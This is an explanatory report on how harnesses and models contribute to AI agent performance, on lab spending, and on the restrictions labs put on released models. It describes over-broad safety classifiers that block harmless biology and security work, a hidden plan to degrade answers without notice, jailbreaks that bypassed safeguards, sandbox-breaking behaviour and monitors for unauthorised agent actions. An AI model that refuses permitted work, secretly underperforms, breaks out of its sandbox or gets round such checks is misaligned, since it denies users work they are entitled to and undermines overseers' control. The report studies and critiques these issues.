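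That is true in points, but tuned models also have more points to lose. The untuned Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score when moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, while the tuned models Nex-N1 and SWE-Lego lost 69% and 29%. The move to OpenCode is better evidence for that conclusion, because it raised the untuned Qwen3-30B's score by 2.4 points and lowered that of its tuned version, Nebius, by 13.9.

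Even after these losses, the tuned models usually beat the untuned ones in the same harness. The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, which scored 8.4% against the untuned model's 18.4% because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read. This is more a compatibility problem than a lack of ability, but the user still gets a worse result.

Thangarajah and colleagues' own planning model kept some of its gain in harnesses it hadn't trained with. Without a separate planning step, it beat its untuned version by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. It did slightly better in a newer version of Claude Code than in the one it had trained with. So a model can still perform well after an update to its harness, yet lose much of its advantage in a competitor's.

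One remedy is to train in several harnesses. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, warns that training in only one harness may tie a model's strategies to it. The developers used many small harnesses because commercial ones include extra instructions and safeguards that often don't affect the reward, so the model may learn to ignore them. *ClawGym II* (2026) mixes runs from OpenClaw and Claude Code in the same training batch but calculates advantages separately for each harness.

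The benefits of training a model in several harnesses vary widely. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained only in the ZeroClaw harness gained 13.5 points there, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three raised the gains to 16.0, 9.5 and 20.3 points. But in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters trained on runs from four harnesses gained less than 1 point on average in those harnesses, and had no significant gain in a fifth that was not used in training. Scores differed by 7.1 points across the four harnesses. The model solved only about 6% of the tasks, so it had few successes to learn from.

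Le and colleagues also tested whether to group attempts from different harnesses together when calculating advantages. If every attempt at a task succeeds in one harness and fails in another, the results within each harness are identical, so separate groups give the model nothing to learn from. Combining the groups rewards the successful attempts but may only teach the model habits that suit the better harness. In their experiment, the choice made no consistent difference in the unseen harness.

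Larger developers may have better results. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek describes that model's performance as robust across several harnesses. Liu and Han's results for the model on their larger set of tasks broadly agree. If labs can reliably train models to work well across harnesses, users will be able to switch without losing much performance, and the choice between competent harnesses will matter less, even if any of them is still better than none.

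### Two games

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, needs some parts of a harness less than earlier Claude models did and gains more from others. Earlier models struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, even in harnesses with additional tools that compensated for weak vision and navigation. Fable 5 finished the game in a minimal harness that supplied only screen images, without maps, navigation aids or other information about the state of the game.

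Anthropic let models keep notes in files while playing *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which players build a deck as they go. This improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved the earlier Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

Anthropic gave no underlying scores for either game, so a threefold larger gain could be substantial, or small if Opus 4.8 had barely benefited from the notes. Anthropic also did not report how Fable 5 plays *FireRed* with the older tools. Fable 5 may not need them to finish the game, but they might help it finish sooner.

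The two results are compatible because the tools did different jobs. A map helps a model that can't work out where it is, and training can remove that weakness. A file stores what happened in earlier games, which the model could not have learned in training. A model that writes and uses notes better will gain more from the file.

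## Do the leading labs put their effort into models or into the systems around them?

Labs use test results that outsiders rarely see to decide how much to spend on new models and how much on the software around them. Their budgets and products are therefore indirect evidence of what they expect to work. Most of the spending that outsiders can trace goes into developing and running models. But a growing share of it pays for running agents, and some of the best-known AI results of 2026 came from models inside elaborate systems.

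### Compute for research and for customers

A leading lab's largest expense is compute, the processing capacity of the chips it rents or owns. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times as many as two years earlier. Its estimates for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were about 1.6 million and 1.2 million.

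Labs divide this capacity between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference, which here means running finished models for customers. Epoch AI has pieced together the split for two labs from press reports.

| Lab and year | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 69% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

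By 2025 OpenAI's split was roughly even. Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's inference figure from the company's reported expectations of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin, assuming that the other 60% of revenue paid for inference.

Anthropic's total expenses that year were about $9.7 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Even if every employee had worked on harnesses, Anthropic would have spent more on R&D compute than on its staff. The comparison is crude because some of the R&D compute may have gone into testing harnesses. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training runs for its released models.

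Inference spending is also an imperfect measure of the effort labs put into systems. A one-line answer and an agent's hundred-step repair both count as inference, and in both cases nearly all the computation happens in the model. A lab's inference bill can rise because customers run more agents, even if the lab has done no more work on its harness.

Both kinds of spending are still rising fast. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to its filing for a stock-market listing (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). In the third quarter it spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026). That included $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost much more than the same capacity under multi-year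 contracts, so the rise in spending overstates the rise in computing. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the longer-run growth in spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Anthropic protects research when research and customers compete for chips. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the company will not cut compute for model development below a certain minimum, even if that makes customers harder to serve (Podcast Digest, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). Rao also said that customers switch to a new Opus model as soon as it comes out. If that is true, a lab that neglected its models would lose customers quickly, however good its harness was.

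### Agents in the research budget

Labs also use their own agents to do research, which makes it harder to separate spending on models from spending on systems. Coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That pace can't last, since doubling every month for a year would be a 4,096-fold increase.

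Anthropic has published figures for one week of July 2026, when AI-driven R&D used about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 12% was used to run complete agents, each with a model, a harness and permissions, but many of them help produce the next model.

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* links the first rise in output per engineer to Claude starting to run code instead of only suggesting it. That rise seems to come from the harness, since a model can't run code without one. But Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same day as Claude Code, so the timing doesn't show how much of the rise came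 from each. The second rise came in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. By the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

How much this speeds up model development is in dispute. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's R&D had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because Anthropic's researchers also had much more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

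progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labour includes the work of AI agents. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling compute as well brings the factor to 2. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli argues that the conclusion does not depend on this particular equation. If it holds, agents help build models, but they don't replace the chips on which researchers test ideas.

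Anthropic is investing heavily in both. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI. Under that plan, a good agent is valuable partly because it helps build a better model.

### Training in tool-using environments

Spending on reinforcement learning with tools is the hardest to assign to either models or the systems around them. This training requires an environment, which consists of a task, the files and software the task needs, a harness that lets the model act, and a test that grades the result.

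Leading American labs publish little about the cost. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. DeepSeek gave more detail in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on an earlier open-weight model. The company had generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for agent tasks. This work was part of the training that followed the model's initial training on text, and that later stage cost more than 10% as much as the initial one.

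Much of the labour here is systems work. Engineers have to build sandboxes that thousands of agents can use at once, tools that behave consistently, and tests that a model can't cheat. A large part of the computation goes into running agents, because the model must finish its attempts before it can be trained on them. Yet the result is a new set of weights, so the lab can throw away the environment afterwards and keep the gain, much as Ye and colleagues did with their specialised harnesses.

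An environment counts as part of the system if the question is how engineers spend their time, and as part of the model if the question is where the capability ends up. As models absorb what harnesses do, effort moves from systems to models, but a lab that expected models to absorb most of that work would still have good reason to hire many people to build harnesses for training.

### An index that counts harness gains as model gains

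The broadest public measure of progress doesn't separate them either. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Its highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, so the gain equals about four months of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record a week later.

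Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the statistical method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that model *m* scores on benchmark *b* approximately

σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how sharply the benchmark distinguishes weak models from strong ones. The method then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. It can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

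The equation has no term for the harness, although many of the benchmarks require one. If an evaluator switches to a better harness, the model's score rises and the method attributes the rise to C_m. Suppose a benchmark behaved like CORE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 78% after a change of harness. That benchmark alone would imply an increase in capability of

[ln(0.78/0.22) − ln(0.42/0.58)] / α_b ≈ 1.6/α_b,

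although the weights had not changed. One such result would move an index of many benchmarks only slightly. A general improvement in the harnesses that evaluators use could account for more of the 14 points a year, and the index alone can't show how much. What it does show is that the best combinations of model and harness have kept improving quickly.

### Agents as products

Products give a clearer sign of a shift than budgets do. OpenAI and Anthropic began by selling chat and access to models, and both now also sell complete agents. McAteer says Claude Code reached about $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months. Anthropic's total rose from $1 billion to $9 billion over 2025, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

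Consumer agents followed in 2026. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. *Fortune* reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, without waiting for a prompt each time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that the company's competing agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within a month and a half. Unlike a chat window, these agents need stored memory, account connections and permission rules, so each company had to build much more around its model.

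Revenue from an agent is still mostly payment for running a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025, when its revenue was $6 billion. Claude Code customers pay for the tokens Claude produces, and nobody can tell from the revenue whether they came for the model or the harness.

Terms of sale can also push customers towards a lab's own harness. *VentureBeat* reported that in January 2026 Anthropic stopped other harnesses, including OpenCode, from running on its flat-price Claude subscriptions. Those harnesses could still use Claude through the API, but customers had to pay per token. Since Liu and Han found that Claude Code solved about as many tasks as OpenCode, Claude Code's popularity is weak evidence that it makes Claude more capable. Restrictions like this are the kind of lock-in Messer warns about, but Messer's own chart shows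 that the share of companies using three or more model families has risen from 68% to 81%, so the lock-in has not been very tight so far.

OpenAI develops the core of Codex in public, so outsiders have a rare chance to see how much work goes into a lab's harness. Epoch AI counted 7,524 merged changes between April 2025 and June 2026, about 540 a month, from roughly 500 accounts. Forty-one core contributors had permission to change the code directly. Counting each core contributor's days separately, the total number of days they worked on merged changes rose from 422 in the third quarter of 2025 to 913 in the first quarter of 2026.

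That is a serious engineering effort, but it costs little for a frontier lab. If each of the 41 contributors cost OpenAI $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the total would be $41 million. Epoch AI says the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026 is roughly triple the previous year's budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. The engineers would cost about 0.25% of that. The estimate leaves out the people who work on Codex's private servers, safety checks and sales, as well as the compute for testing it. Even if the harness cost ten times as much as this estimate, it would still cost far less than the compute.

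The comparison shows that labs have not moved most of their money from models to harnesses, though a small harness budget could still have a large effect.

The amount of code has also become a poor measure of a lab's priorities. Microsoft's GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter *Engineer's Codex*, reports that one engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work with AI agents. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. A lab can now produce a very large harness without making it a priority. A competitor can also copy the general design for the price of a few engineers, while a frontier model is much harder to copy.

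### From olympiad problems to Navier–Stokes

The case for systems looked strong at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof then used a trained network to propose proof steps, a search to explore them, and the proof checker Lean to reject mistakes. It needed up to three days for some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

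AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, so its score can't be attributed to a fixed model or a fixed harness. It generated variations of a hard problem, learned from the ones it could prove, and tried the original again with updated weights.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested parts of the first version of AlphaGeometry separately on 30 olympiad geometry problems. The symbolic engine, which derives every consequence it can from a diagram, solved 14 by itself. With a language model trained to suggest extra points and lines, it solved 25. GPT-4 solved none by itself, and the engine solved only 15 when GPT-4 made the suggestions. The gain therefore depended on both the engine and the model trained to work with it.

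A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limits, without the earlier formal translation, symbolic engine or proof checker. This is one of the best examples of a model taking over work that had needed a specialised system.

However, they were slightly more than standalone models. Google's entry, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, and Google gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on olympiad questions. OpenAI said that its model worked without tools or internet access, but it did not publish how many attempts the model made or how it chose among them.

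*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) supplied the missing comparison by testing publicly available models with and without a harness. The harness had a model write a proof, look for errors in it, revise it and check it again until it passed repeatedly. With the harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. Without it, they earned only 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the available points, even when scored on the best of 32 attempts. So a harness could bring an ordinary model to a standard that the labs had reached largely by training special ones.

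The largest mathematical results of 2026 used much bigger systems. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered million-dollar prizes. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Live Science* reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, their combined work would have taken one agent about a century.

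No single model call could have done this, but the harness may not have been the main cause. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same model as one long-running agent with the same total compute, and then run 10,000 agents with a weaker model. No such comparison appears to be public. The earlier arithmetic on repeated attempts suggests why both the model and the harness matter. Running 10,000 copies of a model doesn't help if the model has no chance of finding a key idea. But if each copy has a one in 5,000 chance, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 86%, and a proof checker can then identify the correct proof.

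People may also have contributed a key idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof that speeds can become infinite with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao describes their work as heavily AI-assisted. Two people working closely with AI therefore got a result in some ways stronger than that of the 10,000 agents, so progress on the problem did not require such a large team of agents.

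### Medical diagnosis with and without the panel

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, offers better evidence, because its developers did test models alone. Like a doctor, the system asks questions and orders tests before it commits to a diagnosis. One language model plays a panel of five doctors, who keep a list of possible diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check the quality of the work.

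In October 2026, Microsoft reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The complete system beat the physicians on simulated cases, but these comparisons don't show how much the panel contributed.

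*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the first study of the system, is more informative on that point. It tested OpenAI's o3 on 304 cases from the same journal, both alone and in MAI-DxO.

| Set-up | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

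Nearly all of the accuracy of o3 with the panel came from o3 itself. The panel's clearest benefit was reaching the same accuracy as o3 alone with less than a third of the spending on tests. With nearly as much spending as o3 alone, it added about 7 points. Averaged over models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by 11 points, so it helped most of the others more than it helped o3. The lower cost would matter a great deal to a hospital, but people who read a headline comparing the system with doctors can easily credit the panel with accuracy that the model already had.

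### What the labs do not disclose

Nobody outside the labs knows how many of their researchers work on weights and how many on harnesses, or whether the labs even keep count. Many people probably do both. Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, couldn't say which kind of work had produced the jump in agents' abilities around Christmas 2025. In an interview that McAteer quotes, Kaiser said that the harness, the final stages of training and the underlying models had all changed, and that it was "not that easy to pin down what did it".

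Company accounts don't show whether labs put more into models or into the systems around them. OpenAI's audited results for 2025 reached the press, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Such a payment may cover a training run, a customer's conversation or a test of a new harness. As Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, labs have not published even the compute used to train each model, though they could do so right away.

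Some labs and researchers now want more disclosure, mainly to control the pace of AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that labs report how they allocate compute, arguing that compute is among the easiest inputs to verify and shows where developers focus their efforts (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that outside auditors check such reports, which might list compute for AI research, safety research and customer inference separately.

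These categories would reveal more about constraints than about harnesses. An example disclosure in Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, lists safety classifiers separately, at 4% of all compute, next to 64% for capabilities research. The numbers are invented, but a real report in that form would show whether a lab was devoting more of its capacity to checking its models' work. Research on a better harness and training for a better model would both count as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set aside a category for narrow product development, but they concede that the boundaries are fuzzy and prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities work. For their purpose, the distinction between weights and harness doesn't matter, because gains from either bring more capable AI sooner.

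## What restrictions do labs place on the models they release?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one trained model under two names, at the same price per token but with different restrictions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which came with safety classifiers that stop it from answering certain kinds of request. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity classifiers lifted, went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

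About a week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release. Selected defenders had been using an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, through the Project Glasswing programme since April. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. But it also made the problem easier by blocking far more than it needed to, and planned to narrow the blocks later.

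### What happens to a flagged request

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of early sessions never used Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions.

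The average covers people with very different jobs. A lawyer might never see a fallback, while a biologist in June would have got answers from Opus 4.8 to most work questions. The share of sessions also measures lost work poorly, because a day-long coding job and a single question each count as one session.

Benchmark scores for the next version give a better idea of how much the constraints reduce performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two models have identical weights, so the 5-point gap comes from the safeguards, apart from any chance variation.

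Safeguards can also distort comparisons between versions. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. But Fable 5 got zero on every task where its safeguards intervened, whereas a fallback model could finish such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the fallback model rather than better weights.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the classifiers work well against people who don't try to get round them. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks. Jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing safeguards, are harder to resist. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short early test. Anthropic thinks it is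 probably impossible to prevent them all, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch an attacker before much harm is done.

Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to help catch attackers who spread one job over many requests that each look harmless. This requirement was new for business customers, and it applied even when they reached the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. It soon relaxed the requirement, letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until it could offer a system that keeps the records on the customer's own cloud.

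### Why the classifiers block harmless requests

Anthropic considers many of the blocked requests probably harmless. It calls these the "safety margin" and gives two reasons for blocking them in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fewer dangerous requests get through if a request must look very clearly safe to be allowed. The margin also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

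Even an accurate classifier will mostly block harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. In an invented example, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 2% of harmless ones. It would flag about 201 of the 10,000 requests, of which only one is harmful. Cutting the error rate on harmless requests to 0.2% would reduce the total to about 21, still including only one harmful request. Users can therefore have good reason to complain about a classifier that works as intended.

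Biology queries are especially difficult to filter because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Programmers benefited from the earlier launch, but biologists got little from it.

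### The limit that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, on requests about building advanced AI. According to the system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would make the answers to these requests less useful, with no notice and no fallback. It would do this by changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small number of parameters, or using steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

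Researchers and developers were furious. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called degrading the model without telling the user "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the restriction to work like the others, with a refusal or a fallback and a notice. Its *System Card* (2026) recorded the change by June 11.

The complaint mattered because hiding the restriction made any test of the model unreliable. A researcher who gets a poor answer without a notice will conclude that the model is bad at the task. The hidden version also made the claim that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model less clear. Sun and colleagues count a small trained adapter as part of the model, so if Anthropic had added one for these requests, the two would no longer have been identical.

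The limit still drew criticism after it became visible. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, compares it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write competing software. Anthropic defended the limit by saying that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that without enforcement the ban would favour those most willing to break it. This explains why Anthropic would enforce the ban, but doesn't answer the objection to having one.

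### The June suspension

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on June 12.

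On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

According to Anthropic, the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that fell inside the safety margin. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the comparison is specific enough for someone with the report to check.

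A fault in one safeguard had thus stopped all use of Fable 5, including the great majority of sessions, in which no classifier fired. The order also stopped Mythos 5, even though its users already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and so had little to gain from the bypass. When a lab uses safeguards to justify releasing a model, it makes selling the model depend on them.

Besides the weak classifier, the system lacked a way to verify nationality, which could have let Anthropic keep serving Americans. Anthropic fixed the problem by changing a classifier and left the weights of Fable 5 unchanged. For those 19 days, access to the model depended on the law and the software around the model, and hardly at all on what the model could do.

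One government order is too little to support a general rule, particularly if weaker models could do the same things. The government had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify such an order. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people can find and use it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score low on added capability.

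### Fewer blocks on Fable, more models with blocks

Users had complained about the safeguards from the start. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, called them "overeager" and not especially precise. Anthropic largely agreed. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Axios in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected harmless requests to trigger fewer fallbacks over time.

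They declined, according to Anthropic's figures. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the most recent figures, for the version released in November.

| Version | Reported change | What Fable still hands to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, August update | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks than before | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
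| Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session than Fable 5 | Penetration testing, writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws |
| Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 | Penetration testing, writing exploits, most biology research |

The two cybersecurity figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the first covers sessions in Claude Code and the second covers early testing in three products. If they did measure the same thing, Fable 5.2 would block 16% as often as Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4).

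A classifier can block fewer requests without being more accurate. Part of the drop in blocks with Fable 5.1 came from a policy change that allowed users to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. Fewer blocks help customers either way, but readers could better judge the classifiers if Anthropic also published how many harmful requests each version missed.

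While Anthropic was narrowing the blocks on Fable, it was adding similar ones to other models. In October, its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 alongside Fable 5.1 as models whose safeguards "block most cyber work". Customers who had chosen the Opus line to avoid Fable's restrictions could now face similar restrictions on Opus 5.5.

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), van de Meer, who writes a German blog on computer security, describes a Claude Code session in which Opus 5.5 stopped mid-response and Opus 4.8 took over. According to the accompanying notice, the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, search results and files, so text that the user did not write can trigger a fallback, which is a serious nuisance for an agent that reads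 hundreds of files.

### Access for vetted users

Anthropic lifts some restrictions for professionals after checking who they are. Its Cyber Verification Program, which van de Meer joined, has had three tiers since October, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. A similar programme for the life sciences, developed with the US government, gives approved researchers a version of Mythos with looser biology safeguards while the others stay in place. Anthropic can therefore let one person use a model for virology and another use the same weights for penetration testing.

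Specialists vetted for Anthropic's cybersecurity programme accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters, according to *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) in the French trade publication LeMagIT. Vetting also gives Anthropic considerable power over who can do advanced security work, a point Axios made about both Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

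People can also benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a fixed kind of result. In Claude Security, Mythos scans a codebase the customer chooses and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer has nowhere to type a request for an exploit, and a person must still approve each patch.

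In this product, the harness restricts what users can ask for and receive, which lets Anthropic offer Mythos to business customers who have not passed its vetting. This works better than a classifier for people who only want their code fixed, because they get the stronger model's work without having to prove that each request is harmless. It does not help researchers with questions that the product's designers did not foresee. A list of a program's flaws could also help an attacker, so the product still depends on customers scanning only code that they own.

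### OpenAI's tiers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in a different way. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). A model is at that level if, without human help, it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

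By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the definition. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access and planned to release it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI separately restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later through another programme, Daybreak Blue.

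Astra, like Claude, behaves differently for different customers, but OpenAI sells it under one name. Astra also refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk, and monitoring covers more of their history. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some requests and also uses classifiers, so software outside the model may explain less of the difference between its tiers than between Anthropic's.

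This makes published test results harder to interpret. OpenAI's charts of Astra's skill at exploiting software show results for the model with Daybreak Blue access. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but ordinary customers cannot use the deployed system that achieved this score.

OpenAI warned of the same problem that Fable's users had met. Its safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity. Some of these stops come from a separate monitor for unauthorised actions by the model. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API ends. OpenAI said the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and promised to adjust the checks over time.

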